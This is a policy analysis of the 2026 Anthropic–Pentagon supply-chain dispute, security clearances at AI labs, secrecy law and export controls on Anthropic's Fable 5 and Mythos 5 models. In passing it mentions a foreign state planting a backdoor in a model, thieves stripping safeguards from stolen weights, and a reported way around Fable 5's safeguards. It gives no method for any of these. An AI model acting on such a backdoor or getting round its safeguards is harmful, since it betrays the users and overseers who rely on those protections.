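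The government has a strong case that it may choose its own suppliers, and Judge Lin agreed. A commander has good reason to avoid a tool whose maker expects a phone call before granting an exception. The argument about hidden restrictions is a weaker reason to single out Anthropic because it applies to every lab, and the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Only the question of trust was specific to Anthropic, and the two courts disagreed about it.

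### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth based his designation on two laws, and Congress had sent challenges under them to different courts. Anthropic filed both cases on March 9.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A response to concerns in 2010 about attacks on military technology | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
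| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit only |
| Result so far | Anthropic won on August 27 | The government won on September 25 |

On March 26, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic, and the § 3252 designation. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude.

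The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused on April 8 to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". They did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, explained that the two decisions together kept Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts but let it work with other agencies. Defense contractors could use Claude, except in their Pentagon work.

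At the argument on May 19, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth, and Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

In her final ruling on August 27, Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. For two years the department had accepted the usage limits and praised Claude, and it had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance. Nobody at the department had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the quarrel became public. Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and Michael wrote a four-page memorandum that cited its behavior in the press. Lin also ruled that Anthropic did not meet the definition in § 3252, and that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with it. She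 rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his own powers. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government would probably appeal.

A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the reasoning in detail. Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, held that § 4713 does not require a bad motive and that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes what Claude will and will not do each time it trains a new version, and in the majority's view that counts as manipulating the product in a way that could deny the military its use. Anthropic could not alter a deployed model, but this did not help its case because the department would eventually need newer ones.

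The majority also rejected the free-speech claim, finding that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for advocating AI regulation. Lin had reached the opposite conclusion from much the same events. The rulings do not strictly contradict each other because they concern separate laws, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

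Henderson dissented. She thought the verbs around "manipulate" in the statute, such as "sabotage", showed that Congress meant deceptive and subversive acts, not honest enforcement of a contract term. She also pointed out that whichever lab replaced Anthropic would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. In its petition, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. It also objects that foreign groups accused of terrorism get more notice before a designation than it did. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The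 D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

If the September ruling stands, it strengthens the government's position in every later negotiation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), written for a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling turns a protection against foreign spies into a way to coerce suppliers. That description is partisan, but the opinion's reasoning does apply broadly. A lab could accept the any-lawful-use clause and still train its next model to refuse certain military tasks. Under the majority's definition, that training might also count as manipulation. The panel also relied on Anthropic's open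 refusal of a contract term, so a later court could decline to go that far. Until one does, a lab with defense contracts has a reason to consider the Pentagon's likely reaction both when it decides how to train a model and when it writes a usage policy.

### The contract itself was small

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Spread evenly over two years, the full $200 million award comes to $25 million a quarter, or about 0.15% of that revenue. Even if the Pentagon had spent all of it, losing the contract would have had little effect on Anthropic's revenue.

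The same calculation applies to the other three labs. A contract worth $100 million a year exceeds 1% of a company's revenue only if the company takes in less than $10 billion a year. Google's parent company takes in hundreds of billions. The award would matter more to a young lab with few commercial customers, and military contracts would make up a larger share of revenue for any lab that later added larger classified ones.

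Exclusion costs much more than the contract does. Anthropic told the district court that the full set of measures would wipe out 50–100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other clients with Pentagon ties. It estimated the total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". The government did not rebut these figures, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in making them large. If "multiple billions" means $3 billion, the loss would be 30 times the yearly value of the award:

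| Loss | Amount per year | Share of revenue at the third-quarter rate |
|---|---|---|
| The 2025 award, fully spent | $100 million | 0.15% |
| Exclusion, if it cost $3 billion | $3 billion | 4.4% |

The second figure understates the damage somewhat, because Anthropic was smaller earlier in the year. A loss of that size would hurt, but a company growing this quickly could absorb it. The Pentagon's leverage therefore depended mostly on how far the exclusion would spread beyond the Pentagon.

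### How exclusion spreads

The designation put pressure on Anthropic mainly through Pentagon contractors. Suppose a software company pays Anthropic $10 million a year, including $1 million for work on Pentagon projects. The § 4713 designation requires the company to remove Claude only from those projects, but it would then have to run two AI systems and be ready to prove that it keeps them separate. Dropping Claude everywhere may be cheaper and safer, in which case Anthropic would lose the full $10 million, even though the rule applied to only $1 million of it. After the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping Claude entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

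Businesses appear to have begun distancing themselves from Anthropic before any court had ruled. More than 100 business customers contacted the company about the risks of being associated with it. Defense contractors started reviewing their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to end it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to the Pentagon. Trade associations told the court that their members had terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, partly because nobody could tell them which rules applied when Claude had helped produce something they sold to the government.

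Losing its cloud providers could have hurt Anthropic more than losing sales. Anthropic trains and sells its models on computers owned by Amazon, Google and other large companies that also work for the military. Hegseth's announcement of February 27 barred the military's partners from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, which, read literally, would have included renting it chips. Losing a few billion dollars in sales would have set Anthropic back, but without compute it could not have trained new models or served its remaining customers.

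No statute allowed a ban this wide, and the formal designations of March 3 were narrower. Judge Lin called the wider ban a secondary boycott and struck it down, but it had stood for 27 days before her injunction. During that time, every cloud company had to guess whether the Pentagon would enforce it.

### Whether Anthropic could afford to refuse

By the end of 2026 Anthropic had kept both of its limits, was still one of the leading labs, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The government pointed out in court that the company's valuation had risen and that agencies had not yet terminated its contracts. Judge Lin replied that her injunction was the reason, and that nothing suggested Anthropic would remain unharmed if she lifted it.

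Agencies also still wanted Anthropic's models. In April, six weeks after Trump's order, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model for defensive cybersecurity work. Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials, and the press reported that the National Security Agency, part of the department that had just labeled Anthropic a security risk, was starting to deploy it.

The refusal still carried commercial risks. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It added that customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or ask for extra protection in their contracts. Companies list even unlikely risks in such documents, so this is weak evidence of actual losses. Growth did slow in the third quarter, and the company returned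 to an operating loss. But its costs jumped in the same quarter, and a separate export order in June had disrupted its sales, so neither change can be confidently attributed to the Pentagon dispute.

The department largely got its way on the military's own use of AI. It required new contracts to allow any lawful use, and OpenAI and xAI signed deals while Anthropic went to court. Anthropic kept the right to set limits for its other customers but lost most of its chance to influence how the Pentagon uses AI. None of this gave the government control over Anthropic's commercial releases, hiring or profits.

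Other labs should be careful about taking comfort from the outcome. Anthropic had billions in commercial revenue and a model that officials badly wanted, and a judge stepped in within a month. A lab that earned $500 million a year, a third of it from government contractors, would have faced the same Friday deadline with far less money to fall back on and no way to know whether a court would help.

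## Security clearances and secret research

A lab that keeps its defense contracts still needs government approval for the employees who work on the secret ones. This approval is called a security clearance, an official finding that a person may see classified information. Without cleared staff, a lab can sell the military a finished model but cannot help install, test or repair it on a classified network. Clearances therefore give the government some say over hiring, which the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic did not involve.

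### How clearances work

Employees can get a security clearance only if an employer with classified work sponsors them. Each applicant fills in a long questionnaire about relatives abroad, debts, drug use and past crimes. Investigators check the answers, and officials weigh the results against 13 published guidelines. Clearances have three levels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. The most sensitive intelligence and military programs require further approval and sometimes a polygraph. Only US citizens qualify for a clearance, though non-citizens are occasionally given limited permits.

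Security clearances let the government decide which of a lab's employees may do secret work. The lab still chooses whom to hire, but the government's influence over hiring grows with the share of the lab's work that is secret.

Cleared employees also give up some freedom to speak. They all sign a lifelong nondisclosure agreement, and those with access to the most sensitive intelligence must submit related writing for government review before publishing it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's book profits because he had skipped this review, although the government did not claim the book revealed any secrets.

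The company itself needs a facility clearance. The senior manager in charge, the chair of the board, and the officers responsible for security and insider threats must all hold personal clearances at the same level as the facility's. Other directors don't need clearances if the board passes a resolution excluding them from classified matters. The requirement effectively gives the government a veto over who fills a few top jobs. A lab can narrow that veto by moving its classified work into a subsidiary with separate managers.

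Officials also examine who owns the company. If a foreign investor could influence management, even if it has never done so, the company must limit that power to get or keep its clearance. For a small stake, a board resolution may be enough. A foreign owner with a controlling stake may have to transfer its voting rights to cleared American citizens whom the government approves. Frontier labs have raised billions of dollars abroad, and the Japanese company SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, so this check can affect who sits on a lab's board.

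A security clearance is never final. The government used to reinvestigate cleared staff every five or ten years, but under continuous vetting it now runs automated checks of their criminal, financial and travel records. Staff must also report foreign trips and contacts.

Someone who loses a clearance has little chance of getting it back in court. Thomas Egan was a laborer at a Navy submarine base in Washington State. The Navy denied him a clearance because of old convictions and a past drinking problem, then fired him because his job required one. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal workers' appeals could not review the Navy's reasons, and wrote that nobody has a "right" to a clearance. Courts generally check whether an agency followed its own procedures, but not whether it made the right decision. Contractors' employees can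 get a hearing inside the Defense Department.

A president can use control over security clearances against a company. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency who had defended the integrity of the 2020 election. Trump also suspended the clearances of people at SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company where Krebs worked. Fewer than ten SentinelOne employees had clearances, but Krebs still resigned within about a week.

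*Egan* leaves some room for constitutional claims. In December 2025 a district judge provisionally restored the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer for whistleblowers, after finding that Trump had probably revoked it in retaliation. The judge left the government free to revoke it again through the normal process. If the Pentagon had quietly revoked the clearances of Anthropic's staff instead of labeling the company a supply-chain risk, Anthropic would have had a much harder time in court.

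### Cleared staff and former officials at the labs

Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance before its dispute with the Pentagon, and it says it was the first frontier lab to put models on classified US networks. OpenAI has built a department for this work and has advertised for a *Personnel Security Specialist* to handle a "high-volume" queue of clearance requests, briefings and reports to the government.

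A more senior posting, OpenAI's *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)*, is for a manager to run security for intelligence and special access programs, including the accredited rooms where the work is done. Applicants must already have Top Secret eligibility and a recent polygraph. OpenAI would pay the manager, but government customers would designate that person as their security officer, who could stop work that breaks the security rules. The government would therefore have a say in who holds the job and what work that person must stop.

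Many former officials have also taken jobs at the labs. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times investigation. Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, sits on OpenAI's board, and an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years runs its corporate security. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes a former deputy director of the CIA, and the company has recruited from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its staff. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building that even senior vice presidents need permission to enter.

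In June 2025, the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Reserve, in a unit called Detachment 201. They were the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta, OpenAI's product chief Kevin Weil, and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research. They advise the Army part-time on military technology.

These appointments are weak evidence of state control. A retired general on a board owes his duties to the company, and a lab with valuable secrets has good reasons of its own to hire people with counterintelligence experience. But the appointments do give labs senior people whom officials trust and who already have clearances or can easily get them. If a lab needs someone to discuss a secret request, it will probably turn to them.

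### Vetting to protect the weights

Most proposals for wider vetting aim to prevent the theft of model weights. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without paying for its training, and can strip out its safeguards. In 2024 the research institute RAND proposed five security levels for weights, based on which attackers each level should stop. Level 1 keeps out amateurs, and Level 3 should stop crime syndicates and many insiders. Level 4 is meant to withstand ordinary operations by the most capable states, and Level 5 is meant to withstand their highest-priority operations.

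*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter post, puts the frontier labs at about Level 3. It cites a reported breach in April, when unauthorized people used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on its launch day. This is less serious than copying the model's weights. Security clearances for Anthropic's own employees would not have stopped the breach, so vetting has to cover outside contractors too.

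A company has too little incentive to secure its models on its own. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, gives two reasons. First, the company bears only part of the harm from a breach. For example, if a foreign government plants a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the company's profits are unaffected in peacetime. Second, a lab that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't. Waiting is risky because secure data centers take years to build and models improve in months, as War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) points out.

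This is a good argument for government involvement. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) goes further, arguing that Washington should stop treating lab security as a private business decision. If Washington does so, it will also partly decide who may work near the model weights.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told defense, energy and intelligence officials to form security partnerships with "willing" companies. These partnerships may include help with vetting staff. He also ordered work on a reserve of outside AI experts whom the government could call on.

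Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains why a lab might accept the government's offer. If an employer in California pays an outside firm for an investigative report on a job applicant, state law lets the applicant request a copy, which is awkward if the report concerns suspected spying. Under the offer, officials could keep the sensitive findings and send the lab only a recommendation about access.

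The lab would then be acting on a counterintelligence recommendation about an employee without knowing the reasons for it. If it ignored the recommendation and the employee later stole something, the board would have to explain its decision. Most labs would probably follow such recommendations every time. The government would then in practice decide who holds sensitive jobs, even if nobody at the lab had applied for a clearance.

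### What a clearance rule would do to a team of 100

About 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States were born or educated abroad, according to a 2023 estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited by Just Security. But a clearance depends on citizenship, and the estimate does not give the number of non-citizens. The 70% includes naturalized citizens and Americans who studied overseas.

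Suppose a lab has a team of 100 with the same mix, and a new rule requires everyone on it to hold a clearance. The result depends on how many of the 70 are citizens:

| Assumed citizens among the 70 | Non-citizens, who must leave | Still eligible | Left if one in five eligible people fails or declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 80 | 64 |
| 35 | 35 | 65 | 52 |
| 20 | 50 | 50 | 40 |

Under the middle assumption, the team loses about a third of its members immediately and almost half eventually. The one-in-five figure is also a guess. It allows for people whose close relatives abroad count against them, and for people who would rather join another company than take a polygraph.

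Waiting for clearances would also slow research. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) lists slow clearances as one of four critical barriers to bringing outside experts into government during a crisis. If each clearance took six months and nobody could work in the meantime, the 65 eligible people would together lose more than 32 years of work.

A narrower rule would do much less damage. Just Security proposes matching the vetting to the harm each person could do. Most employees would get only a basic check of their status and a search of official watch lists. People who use unreleased models or test weapons-related abilities would face closer vetting of their foreign contacts, and the few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards would face the strictest checks. If ten of the 100 jobs fell into the strictest group and required a clearance, non-citizens would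 hold three or four of them under the middle assumption, and the lab could give those people other work.

The administration has been inconsistent about foreign staff. Just Security cites a report that officials considered barring foreign employees from frontier models, and that industry objections kept the idea out of the June executive order. Later that month, an export directive briefly had much the same effect as a ban at Anthropic, where many employees are foreign nationals, according to Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*. Yet in August, the White House's science strategy called for attracting top global talent in fields critical to national security. Graham (2026), in *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*, notes that the White House's 2025 security strategy had said such talent "undercuts American workers".

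Visas give the government a more selective way to pressure the same people. Rahman reports in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* that Anthropic warned investors its positions on AI policy could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". The government approved 219 people for H-1B skilled-worker visas at Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. That figure leaves out green-card holders and people on other visas, so it isn't enough to determine which row of the table is right.

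### Three kinds of legal secrecy

The government can require clearances only for work that is classified, or that a company has agreed by contract to treat as sensitive. A clearance rule for a whole lab would therefore be much easier to impose if the government could make the lab's research secret. American law has three main ways to do that:

| | What makes information secret | Does it cover privately created information? | Limit for AI research |
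|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13526 (2009) | An authorized official decides that disclosure could damage national security | Only if the government owns or controls it, or someone produced it for the government | A lab owns its own research |
| Atomic Energy Act (1946, rewritten 1954) | The subject: nuclear weapons, and the making or use of nuclear material | Yes | Most AI research has nothing to do with the subject |
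| Invention Secrecy Act (1951) | A secrecy order, after defense agencies review a patent application | Yes | A lab can choose not to seek a patent |

The Atomic Energy Act has the most sweeping secrecy rules. Information on the subjects it covers is "born secret", meaning it is restricted from the moment someone thinks of it, without an official having to classify it. The act could apply to an AI model that produced a workable nuclear bomb design, but it does not cover a better way to train the model.

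Under the Invention Secrecy Act, the government can forbid an inventor from disclosing an invention even if it paid for none of the work. An inventor who disobeys can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years. But labs can keep their best methods as trade secrets instead of patenting them. Google, for example, did patent the transformer, the design behind most language models, but its researchers had already described the design in a public paper by the time the patent was granted in 2019.

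Congress could pass a "born secret" law for AI. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that agencies would need new legislation, partly because of the major questions doctrine, and that the law would face a serious First Amendment challenge. Forbidding people in advance to publish their research is a "prior restraint", which courts presume is unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

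The government came close to passing that test in 1979, when a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after other people published similar information, so no higher court ruled on the "born secret" rule. A lawyer defending secrecy for AI research would have to show that a paper on training methods is as dangerous as a bomb design. That would be hard when the harm depends on someone else spending billions of dollars on chips.

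Mark and Scher think model weights have weaker free speech protection than research. They rely on a case from the 1990s in which Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer, challenged a rule that he needed a license to publish his encryption program. The courts sided with him because programmers use source code to communicate ideas, although the decision is not binding today. Researchers also read and discuss training algorithms, so these are probably protected speech. Weights are trillions of numbers that only a machine can use, so they probably aren't protected. If so, the government has a better chance of restricting the release of a model than of suppressing the ideas behind it.

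Mark and Scher favor both kinds of restriction, which makes their account of the legal obstacles more persuasive. They also note that prosecuting a leaker can force the government to reveal more secrets in court. For this reason, agencies often punish leaks administratively, for example by revoking the leaker's clearance.

Contracts avoid much of the constitutional problem. Frank Snepp lost his profits because he had signed an agreement, and a researcher who wants a clearance has to sign one too. NSPM-11 also offers companies joint security research with the government. If a lab accepted, officials could argue that the results were produced for the government and can therefore be classified under the existing executive order. They would not need a new law or a ruling that AI research is as dangerous as nuclear physics.

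Researchers sometimes keep their work secret before the government requires it. Before the Manhattan Project, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to hold back papers on nuclear fission. One unpublished result showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Frontier labs also withhold much of their research today, mostly for commercial reasons. If the government took over these decisions, outsiders might notice little difference, but some employees could no longer discuss their work with certain colleagues.

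### Employees who cannot know what the state asked for

Suppose a lab has 2,000 employees, 50 of them cleared, and an intelligence agency asks for a version of its model that will help with cyberattacks the public version refuses to help with. The cleared employees build it. Nobody is allowed to tell the safety team about it, so the team tests only the public model and finds nothing unusual. Most of the directors may not know either, if the board has formally excluded them. A cleared engineer who thinks the project is reckless can go to an inspector general or an intelligence committee in Congress, but not to the safety team or the press.

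There is no publicly known case of a security clearance stopping someone at a frontier lab from speaking up about a safety concern. That is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders would have trouble finding out about one.

Some official rules are also secret. The June order calls for a classified benchmark to decide which models need review, so staff without clearances may not know exactly what would subject their own model to review. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration finished the wider review framework by August 1 but showed it only to selected companies, and that more than 25 organizations have asked for its release. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear in October who had access to the framework. NSPM-11 also has a classified annex.

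Defenders of clearances can answer that most of a lab's work does not need to be secret. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California belongs to the Department of Energy and employs people from all over the world, but only a limited number of them must hold clearances, according to the lab's *Requirements and Policies Manual*. Berkeley can do this because it keeps no classified material on site. A frontier AI lab would find it harder to separate secret work from public work, since the secret and public versions of a model can have most of their weights in common and be built by many of the same engineers.

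It also seems worthwhile for a lab to get clearances for its head of safety and several independent directors, so that someone whose job is to object would hear about secret requests. But the government would decide whether to clear them, and after *Egan* it could remove them from the discussion without persuading a court that they were a risk.

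## Export controls and government review before release

Export controls can take a finished model away from a lab's ordinary customers, whereas military contracts and security clearances mainly affect the lab's work for the state. The Commerce Department used export controls this way against Anthropic in June 2026, without a new law or a court order. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its next launch at the government's request.

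### How a private letter can stop a model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over which goods, software and technology American companies may send abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally publishes a list of controlled items, which exporters check to see whether a sale needs a license. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million, far heavier penalties than those for ignoring a rated order.

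BIS can also bypass the list by sending an is-informed letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs an export license, effective immediately. Commerce has regularly sent such letters to makers of chips and chip equipment about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, and broader public restrictions often follow. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary license applications, but they don't have to approve an is-informed letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, confirmed this to a House committee in July (S&P Global, 2026).

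Export law also covers the release of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States. It treats such a release, called a deemed export, as an export to the person's home country. If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled source code to a Canadian colleague on a work visa, she has exported it to Canada. Permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals under this rule.

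A ban on access by foreign nationals amounts to a general shutdown for most AI services. A lab usually knows a customer's email address, payment details and rough location, but none of these reveals citizenship, so it can't distinguish a French student in Boston from an American one. With a business account, such as a bank's, it can't even tell which employee typed a prompt. Unless the lab has already verified everyone's citizenship, it can only be sure of obeying the ban by switching the model off for everyone. A lab that had done so would lose only its foreign users and staff, though requiring proof of citizenship would probably have driven away some other customers.

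Before 2026 the government had used export controls on AI almost entirely to restrict chips. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended them to model weights, but the Trump administration dropped the rule that May, saying it would have stifled innovation. Graylin and Rosenwasser note in Lawfare that the June letter was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips used to train it.

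### The voluntary review in Executive Order 14409

Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, test their models before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The Congressional Research Service notes that the two labs' agreements did not cover other frontier labs or require anyone to publish the test results.

With Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, the administration tried to make such access more routine and gave the intelligence agencies a larger part in it. In the White House's text of the order, the review has three steps:

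1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model", which depends on a classified test of its hacking abilities.
2. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, who then get the model early.

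The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that the order never defines a trusted partner or limits how long their exclusive access may last. In principle, a lab and the government could agree to restrict a model to those partners indefinitely. The article also cites press reports that officials first wanted 90 days and cut the period to win over skeptical companies.

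How long a 30-day government review delays a release depends on when the review starts. Suppose a lab finishes training a model, needs 30 days for its own safety tests, and expects rivals to match the model 90 days after training ends. If the government tests the model at the same time as the lab, the lab launches on day 30 with a 60-day lead. If the government starts only after the lab finishes its tests, the launch slips to day 60 and the lead shrinks to 30 days. A lab can avoid the delay by sharing an unfinished model, but this shows officials its plans before it has settled them.

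The order's denial of any licensing applies only to "this section", and a later clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law. Commerce could therefore use export law against a model ten days later without contradicting the order's wording, although a company could reasonably have read the denial as a broader promise.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The main events came close together:

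| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| June 12 | Commerce restricts both models, and Anthropic withdraws them worldwide |
| June 26 | Commerce lets approved organizations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 for a small group |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls on Anthropic |
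| July 1 | Fable 5 returns to the public |
| July 8 | Axios reports that the government has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |
| July 31 | Officials date the final text of the voluntary framework |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, and Mythos 5 has fewer because Anthropic built it for trusted organizations doing defensive work. Shortly after the release, researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

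The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The two sides disagree about what happened in the hours before the letter. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and that the company refused. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". A source close to Anthropic told the same outlet that officials had given the company 90 minutes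 to withdraw Fable 5 without giving any details of the problem, and that it never refused to fix anything.

Most of these people are anonymous and all have a stake in the argument, so it is hard to say who behaved worse. But in both accounts, officials first made a request, then turned to export law when they did not get what they wanted.

According to several of Fox Business' sources, the government had also told Anthropic that the release of Fable 5 would be the first test of the new executive order. The order was a week old when the model came out, and the framework for reviewing models was not due until August 1. Anthropic had been talking to the agencies for weeks, but there was not yet a procedure for it to follow.

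Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. When members asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also said no interagency review had taken place, because none was required.

Lutnick partly relented on June 26. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes his second letter, which removed the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed off the market. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, presumably because the government could vet each organization that used it.

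The controls ended on June 30. Anthropic announced four commitments the same day:

- It will give government partners earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign its own technical staff to help with the tests.
- It will quickly tell the government about serious ways around its safeguards, and share its reports on misuse before publishing them.
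- It will set up teams to work on the government's research priorities and provide a "significant" amount of compute for government testing and research.
- It will work with the government and other labs on a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic described part of this as a continuation of nearly two years of cooperation. But in his June 26 letter, Lutnick cited a commitment from Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", so the negotiation involved some concessions. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

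### OpenAI's limited launch

Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, argues that OpenAI's next launch showed the June 12 letter was not only about Anthropic. In the two weeks between the letter and that launch, the letter could be seen as part of the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, which the Pentagon was still fighting in court.

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met officials at the White House in early June. On June 24 Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Two days later OpenAI released it to about 20 partners, and the government approved each customer. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger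 the release but hadn't expected limits this severe.

OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary and, according to Fortune (2026), contrasted it with Anthropic's situation. The contrast is legally fair, since OpenAI announced no order against it. OpenAI had also begun working with officials on the launch before Anthropic lost its models. But Altman publicly called the limited preview "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default.

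These complaints show that OpenAI and the government wanted different things, which makes the case useful evidence. OpenAI still did what the government wanted until officials cleared a broad launch on about July 8, 12 days later. It had already seen what happened to Anthropic, whose product page was empty.

### The framework that the public cannot read

The administration has kept its voluntary framework secret since finishing it around August 1. Officials would not say when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

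Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the text on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act. It then sued to enforce the request, as Allen (2026) explained in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* at the start of September. According to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the government released 132 pages later that month, but they revealed very little.

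The two sides then agreed to narrow the request to the framework, the terms of a related clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, the identities of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the whole arrangement. On October 30 the White House cyber office replied for several agencies that it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would release none of them.

The White House's index of the records it withheld is the best public description so far of its framework for reviewing AI models before release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the index lists a seven-page Word document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The government claims three exemptions from disclosure for it, covering classified information, information protected by another statute, and privileged internal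 deliberations. The last claim looks the weakest, because officials have reportedly shown the framework to selected companies and it is supposed to be a finished policy. The other two exemptions might still keep the document secret.

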